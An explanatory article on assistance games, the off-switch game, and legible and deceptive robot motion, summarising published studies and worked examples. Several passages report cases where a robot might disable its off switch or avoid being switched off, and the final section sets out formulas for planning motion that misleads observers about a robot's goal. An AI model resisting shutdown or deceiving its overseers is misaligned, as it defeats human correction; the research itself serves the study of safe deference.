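# Pedagogic, legible and deceptive robot actions in sequential assistance games

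## Robot actions as evidence: assistance games and the off switch

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without fully knowing her goal. The two share the person's payoff function, but only she knows what it is. Computer scientists use the model to design robots and software that work out what their users want. AI safety researchers use it to study the narrower question of when a capable machine would let people correct it or switch it off.

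When the game lasts for several steps, the person also watches the robot. Its actions give her evidence about its goal, knowledge and skill, and she uses that evidence to decide whether to let it continue. A designer can exploit this. Roboticists call a motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's true goal from it, and deceptive if it leads the observer to believe that the robot is not heading for its actual goal. An action is pedagogic if an agent, human or robot, chooses it partly for what its partner will learn from it. The basic models behind these ideas are small enough to work through by hand.

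### The parts of an assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual definition of an assistance game, which was first called by the paper's title, or CIRL. The game has a set of world states $s$, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. It also has a set of possible goal parameters $\theta$, one of which is true. A reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ assigns a number to each combination of state and actions, given the goal. A prior gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

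Play begins when chance picks a state and a $\theta$ from the prior. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not, though both know the prior. At every step each of them chooses an action, sees what the other did and collects the same reward. (The order varies between papers: Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the human move first and the robot respond.)

The robot learns, although the definition doesn't instruct it to, because its payoff depends on a number it cannot see and the human's behaviour depends on that number too. The model also differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward function by watching her and may then adopt it as its own. If that machine adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee, it would want coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game would want her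 to have it.

In one toy example from the CIRL paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at $\theta$, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple at $1-\theta$. She goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Under one possible policy, she makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. If the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely and then sees her make two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75 on average and the mixed batch 50, so the robot makes staples.

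Let $\theta$ be 0.49. Counting only her own output, two staples (worth 1.02) beat one of each (worth 1.00). But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while if she makes one of each, it will make the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 and gains her 4.1. In the optimal solution she makes one of each for every $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at one half. Her choice is pedagogic, and theorists call a robot pragmatic if it allows for this when interpreting her actions.

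The solution is an optimal policy pair, the two strategies that together give the highest expected shared payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always such a pair in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$, so it doesn't need to store the history that led to that belief. Finding the pair is still hard. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier studies mostly worked with ten or fewer possible goals, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. An optimal pair also assumes that the two players agreed on their strategies before the game began, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in the CIRL paper is unrealistic.

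### From actions to beliefs

Both players need to turn observed actions into beliefs, and the standard method is Bayes' rule. A player multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With two hypotheses, odds are easier to work with. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the action is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

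That leaves the question of how probable an action is, given a goal. People do not always pick the best option, so most of this literature assumes that they are Boltzmann-rational:

$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(a;\theta))$$

Here $Q(a;\theta)$ is the value of action $a$ if the goal is $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. She picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always picks the best action when $\beta$ is large.

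Suppose a robot gives probability 0.3 to "she wants tea" and 0.7 to "she wants coffee". She can reach for the teabags or the grinder, and the right object for her drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. She reaches for the teabags. With $\beta = 1$, that action is $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely if she wants tea as if she wants coffee, so the odds of tea rise from 0.43 to 1.16 and the probability from 0.30 to 0.54. With $\beta = 3$, the same action raises the probability to 0.90. With $\beta = 0$, it stays at 0.30, because the robot assumes she acts at random and so learns nothing from her choice.

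In simulations of a robot learning from demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it assumed an intermediate value of $\beta$ rather than the highest it could. A robot that expects flawless behaviour predicts exactly the same path for many different goals, so the human cannot show it which one is hers.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) traces the formula to Duncan Luce's 1959 work in psychology and shows which assumptions imply it. The main one is that her relative preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available. This assumption fails when options are near-duplicates. For example, adding a second, identical box of teabags to the counter raises the model's probability (at $\beta = 1$) that a coffee drinker reaches for tea from 27% to 42%, though nothing about her has changed. Both $\beta$ and the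 list of options are modelling choices, and poor choices make the beliefs inferred from the model unreliable.

The same two formulas describe a person watching a robot. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) reviews work in which the observer is human and the hidden parameter belongs to the robot. It models the person as expecting roughly efficient behaviour for each goal the robot might have, and as using Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the robot's actions. The robot can then choose actions that maximise the person's belief in its actual goal. In that work, a robot arm exaggerated its reach to the right to signal that it was reaching for the right-hand bottle, and people inferred its goal sooner. Observers also used the timing of a robot's movements to infer its confidence and the weight of what it was carrying.

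### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to keep itself running, since it can achieve very little once it stops. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a single-round assistance game to study what changes if the robot is unsure of its objective but the person at the switch knows what it is.

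The robot is considering one action, worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be negative. It can act without consulting her, in which case both receive $U$. It can switch itself off, and both receive 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait for her decision. If she permits the action, both receive $U$, and if she presses the off switch, both receive 0. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

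Take a rational human, who permits the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Waiting then yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which is $\max(U,0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. Averaging over the robot's uncertainty preserves both inequalities, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the value of waiting. The right side is the best the robot can do without her. If it gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to $U$ being negative, the inequality is strict and waiting is the only optimal move. For example, let $U$ be +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4:

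| Robot's move | Payoff if U = +4 | Payoff if U = −5 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | +4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Waiting beats acting by 2, which is the loss of 5 that she prevents times its probability of 0.4.

Asking first still has an advantage when the robot is more confident that its action is good, but the advantage is smaller. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example of Russell's in which a software assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. If the booking's value to the client is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the averages are 40 and 40.5.

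All this depends on her decision tracking $U$. If lightning decided whether the robot stopped, waiting would be worth some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and the robot could always do at least as well alone. Real people fall somewhere between lightning and the rational human. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of each move for any belief and any rate of human error. In the simplest case she errs with the same probability $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Write $G$ for the expected gain from the cases where $U$ is positive (2.4 in the table) and $L$ for the expected loss from the cases where it is negative (2.0). Acting yields $G - L$ and waiting yields $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$, so waiting is better than acting as long as

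$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In the table, the robot should still ask her even if she is wrong 45% of the time. For the second hotel, the limit is about 1.2%, so a confident robot has reason to consult a human only if she is nearly infallible. The same is true if the errors come from a microphone that sometimes registers her "no" as "yes", which is one of Neth's objections. Ignoring the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where they would not want the car to offer the child an off switch.

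They model human error differently, with a Boltzmann-rational human who permits the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. (Their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of this one, so it measures noise.) This favours waiting, because she is most likely to err when little is at stake. With $\beta = 0.5$, she permits the good action in the table 88% of the time and the bad one 8%, and waiting is still worth 1.96.

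"The Off-Switch Game" reports simulations in which the value of the game peaked when the robot's uncertainty matched what its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty, which a designer might add so that the robot always asks, made it more deferential but less useful. This loss grew steeper as the robot had more actions to choose from.

Neth's deeper objection is that the argument for waiting resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. That theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can reasonably refuse free information, and exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. The objection defeats the guarantee but has less effect on the incentive to wait, which remains large in cases like the first hotel and was always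 fragile in cases like the second.

*The Off-Switch Game* points out a limitation that matters more in a game with several steps. In its model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about $U$ from that source, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference in this case as "hostage to the information architecture" as well as to the robot's calibration.

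### When the person does not know either

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the human would typically have had some chance to watch the robot and guess what it will do. In their formal model, these observations make no difference because the human already knows $U$. Most supervisors don't know $U$, and the robot's past actions may be their only evidence about it.

The following numbers are an invented illustration, not a published model. A robot is either good or bad, and the human cannot tell which. Left running, a good one yields $g$ and a bad one yields $-h$; switched off, either yields 0. If she gives probability $p$ to its being good, leaving it on is worth $pg - (1-p)h$, so she should switch it off when

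$$p < \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

With $g = 4$ and $h = 5$, the threshold is 5/9, or about 0.56. At a prior of 0.5, leaving the robot on is worth −0.5, so she presses the switch.

Now suppose the robot acts first while she watches, and that a good robot checks with her before opening a drawer 80% of the time and a bad one 40%. A check is twice as likely from a good robot, so seeing one moves her odds from 1:1 to 2:1. Her belief that the robot is good rises to 2/3, leaving it on is worth 1, and she leaves it on. If it doesn't check, her belief falls to 1/4 and she switches it off. On average, watching is worth 0.6 to her, compared with 0 for switching the robot off without watching.

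Now suppose the bad robot checks exactly as often as the good one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her belief stays at 0.5 and she switches the robot off. The copying has not fooled her, but she loses the 0.6 because she now switches off good robots as well. She does worse if she has not noticed the copying, because she still treats the check as two-to-one evidence, keeps every robot that performs it, and averages −0.4. She sees the same check at the drawer in both cases, but only in the first are her beliefs about how bad robots behave up to date.

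Game theorists would call this a signalling game, in which an informed sender acts and an uninformed receiver draws a conclusion and responds. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model the off-switch problem this way but reverse the roles, so that the human sends information about her preferences to the robot. In equilibrium, the receiver's belief must follow from Bayes' rule and the sender's actual strategy, which rules out the −0.4 case by definition. That case can still arise with someone who met the robot last week, because she may not know its strategy.

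### Goal, competence and knowledge

A robot can be "bad" in that illustration without being hostile. In an assistance game the robot has the human's payoff by construction, but she may still have good reason to stop it. For example, suppose a robot arm is carrying a full glass towards the edge of a counter. The problem may be its goal, meaning what it is trying to bring about, if it is heading for the sink when she wanted the glass on the table. It may be its competence, meaning whether it can bring that about, if it is heading for the table with a grip too weak to get there. Or it may be its knowledge of the situation, if its camera missed the edge. The motion she sees could be identical in all three cases, but she would want to redirect the arm in the first, take the glass herself in the second, and point out the edge in the third.

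The off-switch paper allows for the third case in a footnote. Even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could lack a fact that she has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous.

People do distinguish a robot's goal from its competence, though imperfectly. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people played an online game with a simulated drone that photographed targets in good and bad weather. In each round, a player could let the drone choose the location or give up three points to take control. The drone was skilled or unskilled, and bold or cautious. On a scale from 0 to 1, players rated the ability of skilled drones at 0.52 and unskilled ones at 0.29, and the risk appetite of bold drones at 0.66 and cautious ones at 0.42. Both ratings helped to predict whether players would let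 the drone decide. Players who liked risk were more willing to let a drone decide if they thought it was bold, while players who disliked risk were less willing.

Many players misjudged the unskilled, cautious drone, which tended to choose easy locations and so succeeded more often than its skill alone would suggest. The researchers had told half the players that another person was flying the drone. In that group, just over half thought this drone's flyer was skilled and cautious, and only a quarter identified it correctly. Among players who knew they faced a machine, about half got it right. Nobody had designed the drone to deceive, but its preference for safe choices made it look more skilled than it was. A robot's action can mislead in this way whenever an observer draws a reasonable but false conclusion from it.

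Knowledge is harder to separate from competence. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of people watching robots learn a task, sorted the observers' inferences into goals, knowledge, decision making and learning. Knowledge included the robot's understanding of the objective, its surroundings and how to carry out the task, and the last of these is close to competence. The distinction still matters when deciding whether to intervene, because a robot that lacks knowledge may need only a piece of information, and because the human may be the one who lacks it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In that model, a robot that shares the human's payoff sometimes does best by not letting her switch it off, even if she is perfectly rational.

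## A robot arm that makes its goal clear

Roboticists worked out the mathematics of legible motion in a simple case, where a robot arm reaches for one of two objects close together on a table. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argued that legible motion, which shows a robot's goal, differs from predictable motion, which matches what people expect. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) added a method for producing legible motion, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) combined the two papers.

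### Two inferences in opposite directions

Someone who sees a friend pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that the friend wants coffee, which psychologists call action-to-goal inference. In goal-to-action inference, someone who already knows that the friend wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action, while predictable motion matches what she would expect if she already knew the goal.

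A robot that moves as people expect does not always make its intentions clear, although earlier work in robotics tended to assume that it would. Its intentions are clear if only one goal could explain the motion. But if two bottles stand side by side, the direct path to the right-hand bottle starts out almost exactly like the direct path to the left-hand one, and an observer learns little until the hand has nearly arrived. The arm can make its goal clear earlier by bending away from the left-hand bottle. Someone who already knew the goal would not expect the bend, so the path is more legible but less predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting. People write carefully when others have to read it but write out of habit in a diary, where a friend would not expect to find careful handwriting.

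### The observer model

To choose such a path, the robot needs a model of how the observer thinks. The model starts from a cost $C$, which measures how inefficient a path $\xi$ would look to her. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use

$$C[\xi] = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |\xi'(t)|^2\,dt,$$

which adds up the squared speed along the path and is lowest for a straight reach at a steady pace. The path with the lowest cost is the most predictable one. The observer does not rule out other paths, but she finds them exponentially less likely as their cost rises, so $P(\xi) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with the robot in the place of the person and cost in the place of value.

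Suppose the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$. For each candidate goal $G$, the observer asks how efficient it would be to get there by way of the path she has just seen. Let $V_G(q)$ be the cost of the cheapest path from a point $q$ to $G$. Then

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \ \propto\ \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G).$$

The numerator takes the path so far and completes it in the cheapest way. The denominator is the cheapest path from the start, and $P(G)$ is the prior. A goal is therefore probable if the hand has wasted little effort on the way to it. (A full calculation would add up every way in which the hand might finish the reach. For a quadratic cost like this one, keeping only the cheapest changes the result by a constant that cancels.)

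An invented example shows which movements the formula rewards. Two bottles stand 3 units apart, and the hand starts midway between them and 4 units back. Both bottles are equally likely to be the goal at first, and the lowest cost from any point to a bottle is half the squared distance. The cost of the path so far is the same for both bottles, so it cancels. The log odds in favour of the right-hand bottle then equal 3 times the distance the hand has moved to the right, and moving forward doesn't change them.

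A quarter of the way along a straight reach to the right-hand bottle, the hand is 0.375 units to the right. The odds in favor of the correct bottle are $e^{1.125}$, or about 3 to 1, so the observer gives it a probability of 0.75. If the hand has instead swung 1 unit to the right by the same stage, the odds are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, and the probability is 0.95. When the hand finishes the reach from there, the whole path is only 4% longer than the straight one.

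The legibility score is the average of this belief over the course of the motion, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

Here $G^*$ is the robot's actual goal, and $f(t)$ might be $T-t$, the time remaining in a motion of length $T$. The function $f$ gives more weight to the early part of the motion because the end of any reach shows the goal anyway. The planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction raises the score fastest.

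### Exaggeration and the trust region

The planner exaggerates the arm's motion without being explicitly programmed to do so. In the example, only moving to the right changes the observer's belief, and belief gained early counts for more, so the planner bends the path outwards near the start. Animators have long exaggerated motion on purpose, and Disney's twelve principles of animation include exaggeration.

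The mathematics also shows when a bend is useful. If the two bottles are closer together, each unit of sideways movement shifts the odds less, so the hand has to swing further out for the same effect. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three objects in a row, the straight path is already the most legible, because any bend would suggest one of the neighbours. A drawback is that the planner may push the hand much closer to an obstacle beside the target than an observer would expect, because moving in that direction separates the goals.

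Three units to the right, well past the bottle, the odds in the example are about 8,000 to 1, and they keep rising as the hand moves further out. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and this cost, the planner can always raise the score by pushing the path further out, which can make the motion arbitrarily unpredictable. The problem is that the observer model allows only two explanations, so a hand moving off the right-hand edge of the table counts as overwhelming evidence that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle. A person would be more likely to conclude that the robot had broken down or was doing something else.

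Their repair is to cap the cost. The planner still looks for the most legible path, but only among those with

$$C[\xi] \le C_{\max}.$$

They call this set of paths a trust region because they trust the model to describe real people there. They acknowledge that the cap keeps the planner away from paths where the model fails but does not correct the model. The designer also has to find a suitable value of $C_{\max}$ by testing paths on people.

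### Tests on video

Dragan and Srinivasa first tested whether predictability and legibility are different properties. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a reach for one of two nearby objects. The reacher was a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human with the head cropped out, and each had one path that scored as more predictable and one that scored as more legible. To measure predictability, they told people the goal, had them draw the path they expected, and then asked how well the video matched it. To measure legibility, they asked other people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero.

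The legible paths scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at a random moment would have scored 2.5. The difference between the two types of path was statistically significant but small, with path type accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. One reason may be that the paths were similar. For HERB, the model's legibility score was 0.67 for the legible path and 0.63 for the predictable one.

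The model's predictions about predictability held for the dot and the human but not for HERB, whose legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one. The researchers then asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers, reflecting several ideas of efficiency where the planner had assumed one. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and a fourth imagined it pushing against the other object for support.

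The second experiment tested the cap by showing the dot's reach to 320 recruits, 297 of whom gave usable answers. The seven settings were no exaggeration and caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. This time the setting accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores. Every cap of 20 or more gave significantly better scores than the straight path, and a cap of 40 gave the best average. The researchers had predicted that scores would fall at higher caps as the motion became confusing, but scores did not fall significantly even at 320.

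The timing of the answers explained this. At high caps, most people answered almost at once, when the first swing to the right revealed the goal, and the rest tended to wait until the end, so few scores reflected the strange part in the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people therefore watched exactly half of the motion before answering. They were more often right, and more confident, with a cap of 40 than with a cap of 320 or with no exaggeration. Those who saw the 320 version were also much more inclined to think that the robot was going for neither object. A supervisor who thinks this has a reason to stop the robot, so too much exaggeration may cause the interruptions that legibility is meant to prevent.

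### Making tea with the robot

Unlike people watching a video, the 18 participants in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) had their own task to do while the robot moved. Each worked beside a real two-armed robot to fill tea orders. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and what the researchers called functional motion, which came from a standard planner that looks only for a path without collisions. All three kinds of motion took the same time to reach the cup.

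The critical order was the third of four, when the two possible cups stood close together. People identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. They did not finish the whole order significantly sooner, because some paused to look back at the robot and check their guess. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage, as the model predicts.

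People also rated the legible motion as slightly more expected than the predictable one. Some called the legible path direct or efficient, and some mistakenly thought the predictable path had started towards the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, and that whichever motion made the job easier came to seem natural. To check, they showed the motions online to 16 people who didn't have to guess the cup, and these people chose the predictable path as the expected one about 70% of the time. People's reports of what they expected from a robot thus partly reflect how useful its motion was to them.

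The functional motion did worst, but the test put it at a disadvantage because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one. One participant said that the robot "tricked me", and others thought it was playing on purpose or had its own agenda. The planner had no model of an observer, so it could not have been trying to trick anyone, but people who assume that every movement serves a goal will see a purpose even in a random detour.

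### Where the observer stands and what she expects

The original planner assumes the observer sees the hand's exact position. But a swing to the right is obvious from across the table and barely visible to someone sitting at the robot's side. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) corrects this by projecting the path onto the flat image the observer sees and measuring its cost there. From the side, the further bottle appears higher, so the planner bends the path upwards.

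Nikolaidis and colleagues also allowed for objects that block the view. The robot moves straight while it is hidden and exaggerates its path only where people can see it. In a test with a simulated arm seen from two angles, people picked the right goal 44% of the time when the planner had allowed for their viewpoint and 20% when it had not. They concluded that from some viewpoints the arm's path alone might not be enough, and that the robot may also need to move its head or torso. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten methods of scoring legibility on the same motions and also found that the viewing angle affected people's judgements.

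Differences in expectation, like those about HERB, are harder to correct. The robot could learn $C$ from demonstrations by the person who will watch it, although Dragan and Srinivasa note that this is difficult for arms with many joints. It could also let people get used to how it moves, but this helped only to a limited extent in Dragan and Srinivasa's early tests. *SLOT-V* (2022) instead uses supervised learning to learn the observer model from data, so the designer doesn't have to define efficiency by hand. All of these methods need data from people like those who will work with the robot.

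A more basic objection is that people may not exaggerate their own paths. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles, with and without an attentive observer to whom they had to make their choice clear. When they were trying to communicate, their reaches took about 750 milliseconds instead of about 650. They also opened their hands earlier and often changed their grip, for example by taking one bottle from the top and the other from the side, but they hardly bent their paths.

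The researchers then put these cues into videos of a simulated robot and asked 30 people to name its target as early as they could. The score was the fraction of the video that had passed when someone answered correctly, or 1 for a wrong answer, so lower was better:

| Cues in the robot's motion | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path only | 0.629 |
| Slower motion and changed grip | 0.460 |
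| Exaggerated path, slower motion, changed grip and earlier hand opening | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made people worse at the task. Kebüde and colleagues suggest this may be because everyone watched from one angle on a flat screen, where depth is hard to judge, and because the robot bent its path only horizontally, away from the other object. They also copied the bend from a human participant, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's planner would have calculated it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against exaggeration as a general rule than against optimising for a particular observer.

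Other evidence supports this. Kebüde and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which straight motions showed intent better than curved ones. They also report that Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, found simple and straight motions as expressive as legible ones on some robots, depending on how humanlike the robot was. Curved paths do help in the ambiguous cases they were designed for, but a designer cannot count on them to help with every robot and every observer.

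### Showing the robot's guess about the person

Recent work has changed what robots use legible motion to show and how they produce it. Newer systems learn to generate it from examples, whereas the original planner optimised one path at a time. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a model that can make a reaching motion anywhere from ambiguous to clear, though it was tested only in simulation and without human participants. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier learned method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is, which determines whether exaggerating the motion is worthwhile. A control that makes motion less clear could clearly also be used to hide a robot's goal, and Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), had already extended the original mathematics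 to deception.

A robot can also signal its destination when people only need to know how to get past it. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a narrow corridor while a robot came the other way. When the robot signalled its destination, it drove down the middle, because its destination lay straight ahead. People rated its competence at 4.6 out of 9, and some complained that it took the same path as they did. Two versions that signalled which side they would pass on, and adapted to the person, scored about 5.7. In a second study, also of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

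In an assistance game, the robot tries to pursue the person's goal, so she mainly needs to know what goal it has inferred. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system for this purpose in *Legible Shared Autonomy*. It is intended for people with motor impairments who steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what they want and helps. Ordinary assistance takes the shortest path to the guessed object. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell which one the robot has guessed, so she keeps steering when she could let go, or notices a mistake only when the arm is well off course.

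Their robot scores each possible movement $a$ by how strongly it points to the guessed goal $\theta^*$ over the most easily confused alternative:

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \log \pi_H(a \mid \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \ne \theta^*} \pi_H(a \mid \theta)$$

Here $\pi_H(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a user with goal $\theta$ would make that movement herself. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so it measures how far the movement should shift an observer's odds. The robot adds a multiple of this score to a measure of progress towards the object and picks the movement with the highest total. It chooses one movement at a time, so it can respond when the user changes direction. If the robot's confidence in its guess is below 60%, the user keeps her normal share of control. The robot takes a larger share only as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the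 object.

In a simulation with 20 people, Liu and colleagues paused the motion halfway and asked which object the robot had inferred. People answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, hardly better than chance for two objects, compared with 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with strong legibility. On a real arm, 15 people put 27% less effort into steering, but the reach took 12% longer. Some people in the simulation found the strong setting too assertive, and on average participants rated it no higher as a collaborator than the moderate one.

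Correction matters most when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should help the user notice the error sooner, but this robot also takes more control when it is confident, which makes the error harder to override. The researchers raise this problem but did not test it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot move more predictably as its uncertainty grows, and that it give way or ask if its motion cannot resolve the ambiguity.

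In the most direct test of whether legible motion improves decisions to intervene, legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to step in. For this study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch an arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to push it onto the right course whenever they thought it necessary. They set the arm to succeed in either 25% or 75% of its attempts, and made its motion legible, predictable or deliberately misleading at first.

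The robot's record did affect how people corrected it, but in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections with the poor robot and 3% with the good one. Of the attempts that would have succeeded, they unnecessarily corrected 2% with the poor robot and 10% with the good one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

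With only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from legibility. The timing of the corrections may also be part of the explanation. With both legible and predictable motion, people stepped in when only 4% to 16% of the path remained on average, and by then even an ordinary reach shows where the arm is going. Legible motion shows the goal earlier, which is of little use if the observer can wait. It should matter more when a late correction is difficult or impossible, as with a spilled glass, but this experiment had no such penalty for waiting.

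## A robot arm that hides its goal

A robot that can calculate which motion would show its goal can use the same calculation to hide it. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) worked out how to do this over seven studies. They count motion as deceptive if it suggests the wrong goal or just keeps the observer unsure.

Most of the uses they had in mind were harmless, such as robot opponents in sports and games, or a therapy robot that tricks patients into exerting more force. They also pointed out that a robot that can measure how misleading its motion is could avoid misleading people by accident.

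### How people would hide a goal

The first study asked six novices and a senior animation designer to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. The disc had no eyes or face, so it could mislead only by the way it moved. When the novices first drew the path they would normally expect, they all drew a straight line, as the observer model assumes. Their deceptive paths in the nine layouts with two goals fell into a few types:

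| Strategy | Share of paths |
|---|---|
| Exaggerate the motion towards the wrong goal (the decoy), then turn to the real one | 67% |
| Switch back and forth between the two goals | 14% |
| Go to the decoy by the ordinary route, then to the real goal | 7% |
| Stay ambiguous for as long as possible | 5% |

In the remaining paths, the robot did something else, such as moving as if it had broken down. The novices varied their strategy from layout to layout, but their comments suggest they did so to try something new rather than because they thought the layouts required it.

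The animator moved the disc sideways until it lined up with the decoy, then moved it toward the decoy and turned it away just before it arrived. He also drew a path that was ambiguous for most of its length, but judged it less deceptive because an observer would believe in the wrong goal for less time and with less confidence.

In the fifth study, a motion-capture system recorded six people as they tried to reach deceptively. Three exaggerated their movement towards the wrong object, one lined up a hand with it first, and one relied mostly on the torso. The sixth reached normally for the wrong object because they thought an opponent in a game would find exaggeration suspicious. The planner cannot account for this because its model of the observer does not include suspicion.

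### The observer model in reverse

To plan deceptive motion, Dragan and colleagues kept the goal-inference formula they had used for legible motion and changed the objective. The planner now looks for the path $\xi$ that makes the observer's belief in the actual goal $G^*$ as low as possible over the whole motion:

$$\min_\xi \int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

With only two candidate goals, the two beliefs sum to 1, so minimising belief in the true goal is the same as maximising belief in the decoy. With three or more, the designer can use the exaggeration strategy, which is to pick a decoy $G_D$ and maximise $\int P(G_D \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$.

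For switching, the designer writes a schedule $\sigma(t)$ that names the goal to suggest at each moment, and the planner maximises $\int P(\sigma(t) \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$. Dragan and colleagues divided the motion into quarters and suggested the decoy, the real goal, the decoy and the real goal in turn. For ambiguity, the planner keeps the two beliefs as close together as it can:

$$\min_\xi \int \big|P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)}) - P(G_D \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\big|\,dt$$

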